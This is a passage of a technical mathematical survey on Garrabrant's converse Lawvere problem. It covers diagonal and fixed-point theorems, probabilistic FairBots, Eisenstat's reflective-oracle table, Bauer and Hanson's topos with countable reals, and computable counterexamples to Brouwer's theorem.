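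A space may be impossible even when the standard diagonal argument doesn't rule it out, and partially ordered sets provide a similar example. A partially ordered set, or poset, is a set in which some members count as below others. Let {0, 1} be the poset with 0 below 1. The only function from {0, 1} to itself without a fixed point swaps 0 and 1, which reverses their order, so every order-preserving function on {0, 1} has a fixed point. Lawvere's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a poset Y with an order-preserving map onto all the order-preserving functions from Y to {0, 1}. Trimble's *Cantor's theorem for posets* nevertheless proves that no poset has such a map.

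The natural numbers give a simple example. An order-preserving function from them to {0, 1} is either always 0 or switches to 1 at some number and stays there. There are as many of these functions as there are numbers, so they can be listed, but not in an order-preserving way. The function that switches at 5 is above those that switch at 6, 7, 8 and so on, so infinitely many functions would have to come before it in the list. Trimble uses a subtler diagonal argument to cover every poset.

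### An agent that matches its opponent

The FairBot of provability logic cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will. With probabilities, a FairBot F could instead cooperate exactly as often as its opponent cooperates with it:

E(F, x) = E(x, F) for every x.

A converse Lawvere space comes close to providing a FairBot. For any agent a, the policy of cooperating with each agent x with probability E(x, a) is continuous, so some agent b follows it. Then b treats each agent x the way x treats a. To be a FairBot, b would have to be the same agent as a, and nothing guarantees that.

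Garrabrant therefore posed a stronger problem. The map from agents to the policies they follow is "ubiquitous" if every continuous assignment of policies to agents gives at least one agent the policy it already follows. A ubiquitous map reaches every policy, because we can assign the same policy to all agents, and some agent must then follow it. To obtain a FairBot, we assign to each agent a the policy that responds to every agent x with E(x, a). Some agent F already follows its assigned policy, so E(F, x) = E(x, F) for every x.

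The same method produces an UnfairBot U with E(U, x) = 1 − E(x, U). If agents couldn't randomize, a game between F and U would have no consistent outcome, because F would have to copy U while U did the opposite of F. With randomization, each cooperates with probability 1/2. When F plays a copy of itself, the condition reduces to E(F, F) = E(F, F), which any probability satisfies. Copying the opponent's probability of cooperating therefore doesn't guarantee that two such agents cooperate, whereas Löb's theorem guarantees it for the FairBots that search for proofs.

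Garrabrant points out that reflective oracles already provide a FairBot of this kind. He thinks they may offer everything one would want from a ubiquitous map except simplicity, since a suitable space would let theorists avoid dealing with computability and "hemicontinuity". Hemicontinuity is a form of continuity for set-valued maps, closely related to the closed-graph condition in Kakutani's theorem.

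### Spaces with too little precision or too few agents

David Simmons proved several negative results in the discussion of *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*. One of them is that if X is a metric space and E is uniformly continuous, the rows of E cannot include every uniformly continuous function. Uniform continuity means that for any tolerance, there is a distance such that any two inputs closer than that distance give outputs within the tolerance of each other. This is a natural requirement if an agent must calculate its probability to a given precision with a fixed amount of work, whoever the opponent is.

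The reason is that all the rows share one limit on how fast they can change. Suppose X is [0, 1] and E(a, x) changes by at most 100 times the distance x moves. The function √x is uniformly continuous, but it rises by 0.001 between 0 and 0.000001, ten times the change E allows, so no agent follows it. A looser limit on E would allow √x but exclude some other function.

Simmons also considered how much precision E needs for a restricted set of policies. Suppose again that agents are strings of 0s and 1s, and that a policy chooses an act with certainty after looking at the first n digits of its opponent. There are 2^(2ⁿ) such policies, so E must read at least 2ⁿ digits of an agent to know which policy it follows. That is 1,024 digits when n is 10, and more than a million when n is 20.

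Simmons extended his result from uniform continuity to ordinary continuity when X is a locally compact Polish space. A Polish space has a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every point, and a distance under which no limits are missing. In a locally compact space, every point has a compact region around it. The line, the plane and the space of infinite 0–1 strings all meet these conditions, so none of them is a converse Lawvere space.

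A different argument rules out any X that has a distance and is a union of countably many compact pieces, which includes every manifold (curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts). Take X to be the real line, which is the union of the intervals [−1, 1], [−2, 2], [−3, 3] and so on. Let Y consist of 0 and the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …. A function on Y is continuous exactly when its values at 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converge to its value at 0. Every such function extends to a continuous function on the whole line, so if the agents between them follow every continuous policy, their responses to Y must include every continuous function on Y.

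Because each interval is compact and E is continuous, each interval has some N such that E(a, 1/n) is within 0.004 of E(a, 0) for every agent a in the interval and every n from N onwards. Changing the value of one of these agents' responses at 1/N by 0.01 gives a function whose value there differs from its value at 0 by more than 0.004, so no agent in the interval produces it. The same argument works for smaller changes, with a smaller tolerance and a larger N. So the functions on Y that the interval's agents produce form a closed set that contains no ball in the space of all continuous functions on Y. That space is a complete metric space, and the Baire category theorem states that countably many closed sets of this kind cannot fill such a space. The intervals together therefore miss some continuous function on Y, and no agent on the line follows a policy that extends it.

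### Fixed points cannot be chosen continuously

Garrabrant first asked for a homeomorphism between X and its policies, meaning a continuous one-to-one correspondence whose inverse is also continuous. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. With a homeomorphism, a small change in a policy would make only a small change in the agent that follows it. The proof of Brouwer's theorem from a converse Lawvere space goes from a function g to a policy, then to an agent a, then to the fixed point E(a, a). If every step were continuous, the proof would give every g a fixed point that varied continuously with g.

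No method can do that. Let g_t be x + t between 1/3 and 2/3, and let it be constant on either side of that range:

- g_t(x) = 1/3 + t when x is below 1/3.
- g_t(x) = x + t when x is from 1/3 to 2/3.
- g_t(x) = 2/3 + t when x is above 2/3.

When t = 0, every point from 1/3 to 2/3 is fixed. When t is slightly above 0, the only fixed point is 2/3 + t, and when t is slightly below 0, the only one is 1/3 + t. The function hardly changes as t rises through 0, but its fixed point jumps from about 1/3 to about 2/3, so no choice of fixed point at t = 0 can make the fixed point vary continuously with t.

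The argument needs only a continuous way to find an agent for any given policy, so it rules out every space with such a method, even if several agents follow the same policy. A converse Lawvere space must have an agent for every policy, but it need not have a continuous way to find one, so the argument does not settle the original problem.

One suggestion in the discussion was to start with a space in which every continuous function from the space to itself is represented by a point of the space. The problem would be solved if this space also contained a copy of [0, 1] and had a continuous map onto that copy that left every point of the copy fixed. A policy would then be a continuous function from the space to itself whose values all lie in the copy, so some point would represent it. That point would follow the policy when its outputs were mapped onto the copy.

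The best-known spaces of this sort are called reflexive. The definition in *reflexive object*, an entry in the online category theory reference nLab, requires continuous ways to code each function as a point and to decode it. The argument about g_t then applies, so a reflexive space cannot be mapped onto a copy of [0, 1] in the suggested way. Rice (1996), in *Reflexive objects in topological categories*, had already shown that the only continuous images of [0, 1] in a reflexive Tychonoff space are single points. In a Tychonoff space, continuous functions to [0, 1] can separate any point from any closed set that doesn't contain it.

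### Scott's domains and spaces of beliefs

Around 1970 Dana Scott constructed spaces, called domains, that represent all their own continuous functions. He needed them to interpret the untyped lambda calculus, a formal language in which any expression can be applied to any expression, including itself. Higuchi's collection of all sets of natural numbers, with its restricted functions, is one of Scott's examples. nLab describes another, which is the limit of a sequence of spaces. The sequence starts with a suitable ordered set D₀, and each later space consists of the continuous functions from the previous space to itself. The limit corresponds exactly to its own space of continuous functions.

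Scott's spaces don't solve Garrabrant's problem, because their continuous functions to [0, 1] are all constant. The points are ordered by how much information they contain, and the least point, ⊥, contains none. An open set that contains a point also contains everything above it, so the only open set that contains ⊥ is the whole space. Suppose f is a continuous function to [0, 1] with f(⊥) = 0.3. The points where f is between 0.29 and 0.31 form an open set that contains ⊥, so f is between 0.29 and 0.31 everywhere. The same is true for any narrower range around 0.3, so f is 0.3 everywhere. Every agent would therefore ignore its opponent. All agents would also cooperate with the same probability, because a continuous map from agents to cooperation probabilities would be constant too, so the space would lack an agent for every other constant policy.

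Another option is to let agents output ranges of probabilities, such as [0.2, 0.6], and treat [0, 1] as no information. Scott's methods then apply, but the fixed points may be uninformative. For example, replacing p by 1 − p sends the range [u, v] to [1 − v, 1 − u]. Both the single value 1/2 and the range [0, 1] are fixed points, and Scott's method produces the less informative one, [0, 1]. A contrary agent would then have no definite probability of cooperating, much as a program that never halts has no output.

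A space that contains every possible belief does exist, however. Game theorists use the word "type" for a complete description of what a player believes about the world and the other players' types. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space. For two players and a compact set S of states of the world, it is a compact space T that is homeomorphic to the space of probability distributions over S × T. Types therefore correspond one-to-one with beliefs about the state and the other player's type. The construction starts with beliefs about S, adds beliefs about S and the other player's beliefs about S, and continues in this way. The probability distributions on a compact space also form a compact space, so the layers have a limit with the required property.

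Policies can't be built up in the same way. Each new layer of beliefs refines the previous one, so the older beliefs survive as summaries of the new ones. But adding an agent to X adds an opponent to which every policy must respond, and some of the old policies may have no continuous way to do so. For example, if X is [0, 1] without the point 1/2, a policy may jump from 0 to 1 across the gap, but it can't be extended continuously to the missing point. So removing agents can make new policies possible. Policies also lack the compactness that the type-space construction relies on. If X is compact and infinite, its continuous functions to [0, 1] do not form a compact space because, as with the functions on Y, they need not settle down at any common rate.

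### McCallum's claimed answer

In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) claims to prove from the standard axioms of set theory that no converse Lawvere space exists. His main idea is that Lawvere's proof is constructive, since it shows how to obtain the fixed point from the table, while Brouwer's theorem is not. If a table implied Brouwer's theorem, it would have to contain all the missing non-constructive information, and McCallum argues that it can't.

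The proof assumes that a converse Lawvere space exists and reproduces it inside a restricted mathematical universe. This universe satisfies RCA₀, a set of axioms in ordinary logic that guarantees, roughly, only what a program could compute from information already in the universe. It does not satisfy weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite tree of finite 0–1 strings has an infinite path. Given RCA₀, Brouwer's theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma. McCallum concludes that the universe contains a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself with no fixed point there. But Lawvere's proof would give this function a fixed point in the universe, which is a contradiction.

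This step fails because the equivalence concerns Brouwer's theorem in all finite dimensions, or in two dimensions, and does not hold for the interval. For [0, 1] the theorem needs only the intermediate value theorem, which RCA₀ proves. If a continuous function f from [0, 1] to itself in the restricted universe has a rational fixed point, the universe contains that point. Otherwise a program with access to f can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. Since neither end is fixed, f(0) is above 0 and f(1) is below 1. The program calculates f(1/2) − 1/2 more and more precisely until the sign is clear, which must happen because the difference is not 0. If the difference is positive, the program keeps the interval from 1/2 to 1, and if it is negative, the interval from 0 to 1/2. Repeating this closes in on a fixed point. The universe contains everything that can be computed from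 f, so it contains this fixed point too.

The function that McCallum's proof requires therefore doesn't exist. A converse Lawvere space may still be impossible, but this argument does not prove it. The objection would not apply to agents that output a point in a square, since the equivalence holds there. However, a proof for the square would not by itself answer Garrabrant's question about probabilities.

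McCallum also claims a positive result that uses two topologies on the same set of agents. The agents are 0–1 strings of uncountable length. Two strings are close as agents if they agree on a long countable initial stretch, and close as opponents if they agree at some chosen finite set of positions. The second topology is coarser, meaning it has fewer open sets. McCallum says that there is a continuous map from the agents onto all continuous policies towards the opponents, and that Brouwer's theorem follows in every finite dimension.

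This result fails Garrabrant's check with the circle. McCallum requires the space of outputs to be contractible, meaning it can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself, but he adds that his proof makes no essential use of this condition. The circle meets all his other conditions, so his method would prove that every continuous function from the circle to itself has a fixed point, but a quarter turn has none. The problem is that Lawvere's argument requires E(x, x) to be continuous in the coarser topology. If it were, a finite set of positions in x would determine E(x, x) to within 0.1. The contrary policy for infinite strings, based on those positions, would then be continuous, and no agent could follow it.

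Higuchi reports McCallum's negative result without reproducing the proof. McCallum also announced both results in a forum post, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*. In the discussion, AlexMennen corrected a side claim about computable orderings, but nobody examined the main proof. No corrected proof or successful construction appears to have been published since, so the problem is best regarded as open for topological spaces in general. Bauer and Hanson (2024) derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's in *The Countable Reals*, but they work in a topos, a mathematical universe in which the usual laws of logic need not all hold.

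### What continuous policies leave out

Even if a converse Lawvere space existed, its agents could not always make the best response. As in the matching-pennies objection, no continuous policy is perfect against every opponent that plays heads with a fixed probability p, because the best response jumps at p = 1/2.

The loss in expected winnings can be made very small. Let a player who wins a dollar for each match play heads with probability 1/2 + 50(p − 1/2), limited to the range from 0 to 1. This is the best response unless p is within 0.01 of 1/2. If p = 0.505, the player plays heads with probability 0.75 and matches with probability 0.5025, while always playing heads would match with probability 0.505. The expected loss is a quarter of a cent, the most this policy can lose against any of these opponents. Replacing 50 with a larger number would reduce this maximum loss.

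The more serious limitation is that X would exclude agents that exactly maximise expected utility, which are the agents decision theory usually describes. Kakutani's theorem can include them because it allows a set of best responses when acts are tied, and reflective oracles include them by randomising between the tied acts. The hemicontinuity that Garrabrant hoped to avoid arises because responses are set-valued, so a converse Lawvere space would be simpler partly because it leaves these agents out.

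## Computability and constructive mathematics give such a collection

Garrabrant's problem has a solution if computability replaces continuity. The agents are then programs that can read each other's code, and a policy is any function such a program can compute. In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), Sam Eisenstat shows that if programs may consult a reflective oracle, a single computable table lists every computable policy. He says this answers the question "in spirit", since it leaves the topological problem open.

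Ordinary programs have no such table. If a computable table E(i, n) listed every computable function from numbers to numbers, with no entry missing, the function E(n, n) + 1 would be computable but not in the table. Turing's universal machine runs program i on input n, and it avoids the contradiction because some runs never end, which leaves their entries blank. If program a computes E(n, n) + 1, the entry E(a, a) is blank, and adding 1 to a blank gives another blank.

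Eisenstat's table has no blanks, and its entries are probabilities. He calls a function g from the natural numbers to [0, 1] O-computable if some machine with the oracle O, when given n, is certain to halt and outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 otherwise. The machine doesn't have to write down g(n). He proves that for every reflective oracle O, there is an O-computable table in which every O-computable function appears as a row.

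### Turning partial programs into total ones

The obvious candidate for E(i, n) is the probability that machine i outputs 1 on input n, but some machines may never halt. Eisenstat's totalising lemma converts any machine M into a machine M* that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 and 1 each with at least the same probability as M.

M* works by binary search, starting with the interval from 0 to 1. In each round it queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above the interval's midpoint, and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, M* outputs the oracle's answer and halts. If it lands tails, M* keeps the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1 or the lower half if it was 0, and starts another round. It needs two rounds on average.

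Suppose M always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The oracle's answers at 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and 11/16 are 1, 0, 1 and 1, which are the first binary digits of 0.7. M* halts in round k with probability 2⁻ᵏ and outputs the k-th digit, so its probability of outputting 1 is

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7.

If M sometimes runs forever, M* divides the probability of that happening between the outputs 0 and 1. The search can converge only to probabilities that the oracle may assign to M, so M* outputs 0 and 1 each at least as often as M does.

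To prove the theorem, let E(i, n) be the probability that the repaired version of machine i outputs 1 on input n. If machine i computes a function g, it outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 with probability 1 − g(n). The repair cannot lower either probability, and they sum to 1, so it leaves both unchanged. Row i of E is therefore g.

The contrary function 1 − E(n, n) is O-computable, so it is some row a of E. Then E(a, a) = 1 − E(a, a), which gives E(a, a) = 1/2. The discontinuous function that equals 1 when E(n, n) is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise would contradict the theorem if it were O-computable. No machine computes it, because the oracle may answer at random when E(n, n) is exactly 1/2. Random answers at the threshold therefore exclude the same contrary policies that continuity excludes in topology.

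Garrabrant had a second reason for requiring continuity. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* explains that agents should be able to use any continuous function of another agent's policy as their own policy. Programs can do much of this. For example, a program can cooperate half as often as its opponent does with some agent b by running the opponent's repaired code on b and tossing a coin. But a program need not treat similar agents similarly, and may cooperate with one opponent while defecting against a copy that differs only by an added comment. Eisenstat considers the computable version equally satisfying for studying reflective agents.

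### An agent for every assignment of policies

The same table solves a computable version of Garrabrant's stronger problem, which asks for a ubiquitous map. Let e be an O-computable assignment that gives each agent i a policy e(i), and let s(i) be the code of a machine that computes e(i). By Kleene's recursion theorem, some machine i behaves exactly like machine s(i). Machine i therefore computes e(i), so row i of the table is the policy that e assigns to agent i.

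The table therefore also contains a FairBot that cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as the opponent cooperates with it. How often it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on the oracle.

In the comments on *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, a reader asked why the result needed a new name, since recursion theory already has a term for the existence of a universal machine. Eisenstat agreed that this was the property he had proved, but explained that a small group of researchers used "converse Lawvere" for the case where the outputs are in [0, 1] and the setting is topological or something close to it.

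### A circular proof of Brouwer's theorem

Eisenstat also derives Brouwer's theorem from his table. Let h be a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself. An ordinary oracle can encode h by answering, for any two intervals R and S with rational endpoints, whether h sends all of R into S. The existence proof for reflective oracles still works when the machines can also look up these answers.

The main step is to show that if a machine outputs 1 with probability x, another machine can output 1 with probability h(x). The second machine uses the oracle to locate x more and more precisely, until it can confirm that h(x) is in [0, 2/3] or that it is in [1/3, 1]. In the first case it outputs 0 with probability 1/3 and otherwise continues within [0, 2/3]. In the second it outputs 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise continues within [1/3, 1]. The ranges overlap because a machine that had to place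 h(x) in one half or the other might search forever when h(x) was exactly 1/2.

The function h(E(n, n)) is therefore O-computable, so it is some row a, and

E(a, a) = h(E(a, a)).

For an m-dimensional cube, each agent is a list of m machines, one for each coordinate. Eisenstat calls the proof circular because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem, which includes Brouwer's as a special case.

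He also notes that O-computability alone doesn't give a category in which Lawvere's theorem applies directly. The analogy would be closer if the O-computable functions were the arrows of a cartesian closed category with an object of all functions from the natural numbers to [0, 1]. He expected something like an effective topos to provide such a category, and left the construction for future work. The effective topos is a universe of sets in which, roughly, every function comes with a program that computes it.

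### Why the real numbers might be countable

Bauer and Hanson construct a topos where Lawvere's theorem does apply directly. In it, the natural numbers map onto the real numbers, which Cantor's theorem seems to forbid. They presented the result as work in progress in May 2022 and revised the paper in April 2026.

They start from the fact that Cantor's theorem, which says that no list contains every real number, has no constructive proof. His diagonal argument proves constructively that no list contains every infinite string of 0s and 1s. But constructive mathematics cannot show that every real number has a binary expansion, so the result about strings doesn't carry over to the reals.

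Cantor's earlier proof deals with the reals themselves. Given a list a₀, a₁, a₂, … of real numbers, divide [0, 1] into fifths. If a₀ is above 2/5, keep the first fifth, and if a₀ is below 3/5, keep the last fifth. In both cases a₀ is outside the part that remains. Do the same with a₁ inside that part, and continue. The intervals shrink to a number that is not on the list.

When a₀ is between 2/5 and 3/5, both instructions apply, so the proof needs a way to choose between them. The law of excluded middle allows a rule such as keeping the first fifth whenever a₀ is above 2/5 and the last fifth otherwise. The axiom of countable choice, which allows an infinite sequence of arbitrary picks, would also work. Bauer and Hanson use neither principle, so the proof cannot continue past this step.

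A program that has approximations to a₀ can always make the pick, but its pick may depend on the approximations. If a₀ is 1/2, a program that keeps the first fifth when its approximation is at least 1/2, and the last fifth otherwise, will keep the first when given 0.501 and the last when given 0.499. The number it ends up with then depends on how the numbers in the list are approximated as well as on the numbers themselves.

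### Miller sequences

Joseph Miller found a way to use this dependence. An oracle is an infinite string of 0s and 1s whose digits a program can look up. It represents a sequence μ of numbers in [0, 1] if it contains a binary expansion of every term. Several oracles can represent the same sequence, because some numbers have two binary expansions, such as 1/2, which is both 0.1000… and 0.0111….

A number n is a μ-index of x if program n computes x whenever it has an oracle that represents μ, whichever oracle that is. The approximations it outputs may vary with the oracle, but they must always approach x. A Miller sequence is a sequence μ such that

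if n is a μ-index of a number x in [0, 1], then μ(n) = x.

Any number that a program can compute from the sequence alone is therefore already in the sequence, at the position given by the program's code number.

Such a sequence remains consistent even when a program is designed to contradict it. Let program n read the first binary digit of μ(n), then output the number 1 if the digit is 0 and the number 0 if the digit is 1. If μ(n) were below 1/2, the digit would be 0 with every oracle, so n would be a μ-index of 1 and μ(n) would have to be 1. If μ(n) were above 1/2, it would have to be 0 for the same reason. So μ(n) = 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with some oracles and 0 with others, so n is not a μ-index of anything and the definition places no constraint on μ(n).

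The existence proof treats every program as if it gave a range of numbers:

1. Take a sequence a, an oracle that represents it, and a program n. Start with the interval [0, 1] and narrow it each time the program outputs another approximation, ignoring any approximation that conflicts with the earlier ones. If the program computes a number x in [0, 1], the interval shrinks to x. If it outputs nothing, the interval stays [0, 1].
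2. Do this for every oracle that represents a, and let Jₙ(a) be the smallest interval that contains all the results.
3. Let F(a) be the set of all sequences b whose n-th term lies in Jₙ(a) for every n.

For the contrary program, Jₙ(a) is {1} when a(n) is below 1/2, {0} when a(n) is above 1/2, and the whole interval [0, 1] when a(n) is 1/2. This is the best-response map of the traveller who avoids Death when the trip is free.

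F(a) is never empty, and it is convex because each Jₙ(a) is an interval. Bauer and Hanson check that the graph of F is closed, using the compactness of the space of oracles and the fact that each stage of the narrowing depends on finitely many digits of the oracle. A version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite-dimensional cubes then gives a sequence μ that belongs to F(μ). If n is a μ-index of x, then Jₙ(μ) contains only x, so μ(n) = x. They remark that it is "ironic or fascinating" to find such classical theorems at the base of a constructive universe.

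Miller originally asked whether a single string of 0s and 1s can always capture exactly the information in a sequence of reals, and no string can do so for his sequences. Andrews et al. note in *Characterizing the continuous degrees* that the same is true of Leonid Levin's "neutral measures", relative to which every infinite string counts as random.

### Programs that must work with every oracle

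One way to build a topos is to accept a statement only if some program, called a realizer, supplies evidence for it. For "A or B", the realizer must identify which one holds and give evidence for it. For "every x has a y such that …", it must turn any description of x into a description of a suitable y.

The effective topos uses ordinary programs as realizers. Seen from outside, it has only countably many real numbers, since there are countably many programs, but inside the topos the reals are uncountable because none of its functions lists them all. Bauer and Hanson point out that every ordinary realizability topos satisfies countable choice, so Cantor's nested-interval proof works there.

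They therefore fix a Miller sequence μ and require each realizer to work with every oracle that represents μ. This is parameterised realizability, and the oracle is the parameter. Countable choice then no longer holds in general. In the effective topos, a program that finds a suitable y for each number n returns one y for each n, which defines a function. With a parameter, the program may return different values of y for the same n when given different oracles, so there may be no function that picks a y for each n.

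The real numbers here are the Dedekind reals, each of which is a division of the rational numbers into those below it and those above it. In this topos, a description of a real number x amounts to a program that, given any k, outputs a rational number within 2⁻ᵏ of x, whichever oracle it has. So the programs that describe x are exactly its μ-indices.

To show that every real number x in [0, 1] occurs in μ, a realizer has to turn any description of x into a position where x occurs. If program n describes x, then n is a μ-index of x, so μ(n) = x by the definition of a Miller sequence. The realizer can therefore return n unchanged.

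Stretching the interval extends the result to the whole real line. The map that sends a pair (m, n) to m(2μ(n) − 1) reaches every real number, because every real number lies between −m and m for some m.

Lawvere's theorem needs more than a list of numbers. It needs a list of all functions from the natural numbers to [0, 1], which are the points of the Hilbert cube. In the topos, a program m describes such a function f if it turns each n into a position where f(n) occurs in μ. That position may depend on the oracle, so m doesn't directly give a single position for f(n). Bauer and Hanson get around this by writing a new program, with code ℓ(m, n), that runs m on n and then computes the term of μ at the resulting position. Every oracle leads this program to the same number, f(n), so ℓ(m, n) is a μ-index of f(n) and

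μ(ℓ(m, n)) = f(n).

Writing the new program doesn't require running m, so ℓ is computable without any oracle. The table with entries E(m, n) = μ(ℓ(m, n)) therefore lists every function in the topos from the natural numbers to [0, 1].

### Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's

Let g be any map in the topos from [0, 1] to itself. The sequence whose nth term is g(E(n, n)) is some row a of the table, so E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), and E(a, a) is a fixed point of g. A sequence of points in the Hilbert cube is a table of numbers, which can be listed in a single sequence. The natural numbers therefore also map onto the sequences of points in the cube, so by Lawvere's theorem every map from the Hilbert cube to itself has a fixed point. The same method works for cubes of any finite dimension.

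This version of Brouwer's theorem doesn't assume that g is continuous. It still holds because the topos has no functions with a jump, such as one that is 0 at 0 and above 1 at every positive number. If it had one, we could tell whether two real numbers x and y were equal by applying the function to the distance between them. We could then carry out each step of Cantor's proof by a definite rule, and the reals would be uncountable.

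Fixed points must nevertheless jump in some cases. Let g add x to its input and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. If x is positive, the only fixed point is 1, and if x is negative, the only one is 0. The topos can still supply a fixed point for every x, because the fixed point may depend on which program describes x. Two programs that describe the number 0 may lead to different fixed points, so this doesn't define a function of x.

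This example also shows that every real number x in the topos is at least 0 or at most 0, a principle that cannot be proved in constructive mathematics. Let y be a fixed point of g. If y is above 1/3, x cannot be negative, and if y is below 2/3, x cannot be positive. At least one of these conditions on y always holds, and rational approximations to y are enough to find one that does.

### What fails and what remains open

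Bauer and Hanson establish the following about their topos:

| Statement | Status in the topos |
|---|---|
| Every statement is either true or false (excluded middle) | Fails |
| Countable choice | Fails |
| Any two real numbers are either equal or unequal | Fails |
| Every infinite string of 0s and 1s either contains a 1 or consists only of 0s | Fails |
| Every real number is at least 0 or at most 0 | Holds |
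| A function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 is 0 somewhere in between | Holds |
| Every function from the reals to the reals is continuous | Open |

Miller supplied the idea behind the fourth result. If the statement about strings were true, one could tell whether two irrational numbers were equal. To test whether a positive number x equals 1, one could then compare x√2 with √2, x√3 with √3 and x√5 with √5. At most one of the products is rational, so at most one test can go wrong, and any answer that two tests share is correct. Equality of real numbers would then be decidable, and the reals would be uncountable again.

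In ordinary computable analysis, every computable function on the reals is continuous, but Bauer and Hanson could not adapt the proof to their topos. They also do not know whether the topos contains a curve that fills a square.

The result depends on the definition of the real numbers. A Cauchy real is the limit of a sequence of rational numbers that approach it at a known rate. In this topos, that sequence must be the same for every oracle. From outside, the Cauchy reals and the Dedekind reals are the same numbers, but the Cauchy reals require better descriptions, and the topos has no list of them. In an online discussion (Birchfield, Swan and Hanson 2024), Hanson said it was an open question whether any topos could have countably many Cauchy reals.

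Countability also lets open intervals with a total length of only 0.01 cover all of [0, 1]. The first interval has length 0.005 and surrounds the first term of μ, the second has length 0.0025 and surrounds the second term, and so on. No finite number of them can cover [0, 1], because their total length is too small. Whenever intervals with rational endpoints cover [0, 1], finitely many of them suffice, so the endpoints here cannot all be rational. Bauer and Hanson (2026), in *Topology in the topos of countable reals*, compare this universe to a geometry in which the parallel postulate fails.

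### A topological theorem behind both tables

Bauer and Hanson's construction closely parallels Eisenstat's, although Bauer and Hanson cite no work on reflective oracles and Eisenstat does not cite Miller. Both constructions start with a numbered list of programs and look for a value to assign to each one. If a program behaves well, its value must be the one it computes when given all the assigned values; otherwise, its value can be anything within a certain range. Both then apply a relative of Kakutani's theorem, outside the system of programs, to show that a consistent assignment exists.

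The topological theorem first puts a fixed point in the table, such as the contrary program's value of 1/2, and the diagonal argument then retrieves it. Eisenstat's charge of circularity therefore also applies to the topos, if the topos is read as an attempt to base Brouwer's theorem on Lawvere's. The derivation inside the topos is sound and takes two lines, but the topos exists only because of a theorem stronger than Brouwer's. In his reply to the reader, Eisenstat saw a similar interplay of diagonal and topological theorems in probabilistic truth predicates and logical induction.

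The constructions differ in how they handle a program that would otherwise cause a contradiction. A reflective oracle gives the program a random answer, so it outputs 1 half the time, whereas a Miller sequence involves no randomness and the program's output depends on which oracle it is given. Both methods rely on having values between 0 and 1 available, so neither extends to the circle. Bauer and Hanson show that the circle is countable in their topos but that the set of sequences of its points is not, because rotations have no fixed points. Their construction therefore passes the check that Garrabrant proposed for solutions to his problem.

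Their work also bears on the setting Eisenstat hoped for. If the natural numbers map onto all functions from the natural numbers to [0, 1], then taking the value of each function at 0 gives a map from the natural numbers onto [0, 1]. If [0, 1] consists of Dedekind reals, the reals are then countable, which is impossible in a topos with countable choice. This excludes the effective topos and every other ordinary realizability topos, including those whose programs have an extra oracle. Eisenstat asked only for something like an effective topos, and parameterised realizability fits that description, although Bauer and Hanson's version is built on a Miller sequence instead of a reflective oracle.

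## What it costs to construct or compute a fixed point

Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems guarantee that the equilibria of deliberation, the reflective oracles and the Miller sequences exist, but they do not give a method for finding them. In constructive mathematics, a proof that something exists must construct it. Hendtlass (2013), in *Constructing fixed points and economic equilibria*, points out that such a proof contains an algorithm with a known rate of convergence. Brouwer founded one of the main schools of constructive mathematics, but his fixed-point theorem, the result he is best known for, has no constructive proof.

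### One dimension

When there are only two acts, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and Brouwer's theorem amounts to the intermediate value theorem. Every computable map of the interval has a computable fixed point, by the halving argument used against McCallum's proof, but no single program can find one for every such map.

The map that adds a number t to its input, keeping the result between 0 and 1, shows why, since its fixed point jumps from 0 to 1 as t rises through 0. Suppose a program reads better and better approximations to t and must print a fixed point to within 0.1. If t is 0, the program reads 0.000… and must print its answer after finitely many digits. Those digits are also consistent with a tiny positive or negative t, and the answer is wrong for at least one of these. The halving argument avoids this problem by treating maps with a rational fixed point separately,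 but no program can always determine whether a map has one.

### Orevkov's map of the square

A computable map in two or more dimensions may have no computable fixed point. V. P. Orevkov gave the first example in 1963. In *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, Potgieter (2008) shows how to build it from the kind of tree Stephen Kleene discovered.

A binary tree is a set of finite 0–1 strings that contains every initial stretch of its members. In Kleene's kind of tree, all programs are numbered, and a string of length n is excluded if some program i, run on its own number i for n steps, prints the string's digit in position i. Strings of every length remain, because we can choose each digit to differ from what the corresponding program has printed within n steps. The tree is therefore infinite and has infinite paths, but no program computes one. If program e did,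 it would print the path's digit in position e when run on e, so long enough initial stretches of the path would be excluded from the tree.

Each string stands for an interval. For example, 01 stands for the numbers from 1/4 to 1/2, whose binary expansions can begin 0.01. The strings at which the tree first breaks off give a list of intervals with rational endpoints. These intervals cover every computable number, because the expansion of a computable number must eventually leave the tree, but they miss the numbers whose expansions are infinite paths.

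Pairs of intervals form rectangles, which cover every computable point of the square. Orevkov defines his map on one rectangle at a time. Each new rectangle has a free side, so he can squash it onto the sides where the map is already defined, then apply the map there. The finished map sends every computable point to the edge of the square and leaves points on the edge where they are. He then gives the edge a quarter turn, which leaves no computable point fixed.

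This does not contradict Brouwer's theorem, because Orevkov's map is defined only at computable points and cannot be extended continuously to the rest of the square. In 1985 G. Baigger constructed a computable map that is continuous on the whole square but has no computable fixed point. At each stage, the map pushes the points that the rectangles have covered towards a target on the diagonal. The targets approach a point that no program can compute, and the map gradually turns the direction of the push from one target to the next. Potgieter notes that this step fails in one dimension. A continuous push along a line cannot reverse direction without passing through zero, which would create a fixed point.

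### Weak König's lemma

McCallum's proof misapplied the equivalence between Brouwer's theorem and weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. The equivalence is a result in reverse mathematics, a field that measures a theorem's strength by finding which axioms it implies over a weak base system. Here the base system is RCA₀, and the equivalence holds in dimensions two and above.

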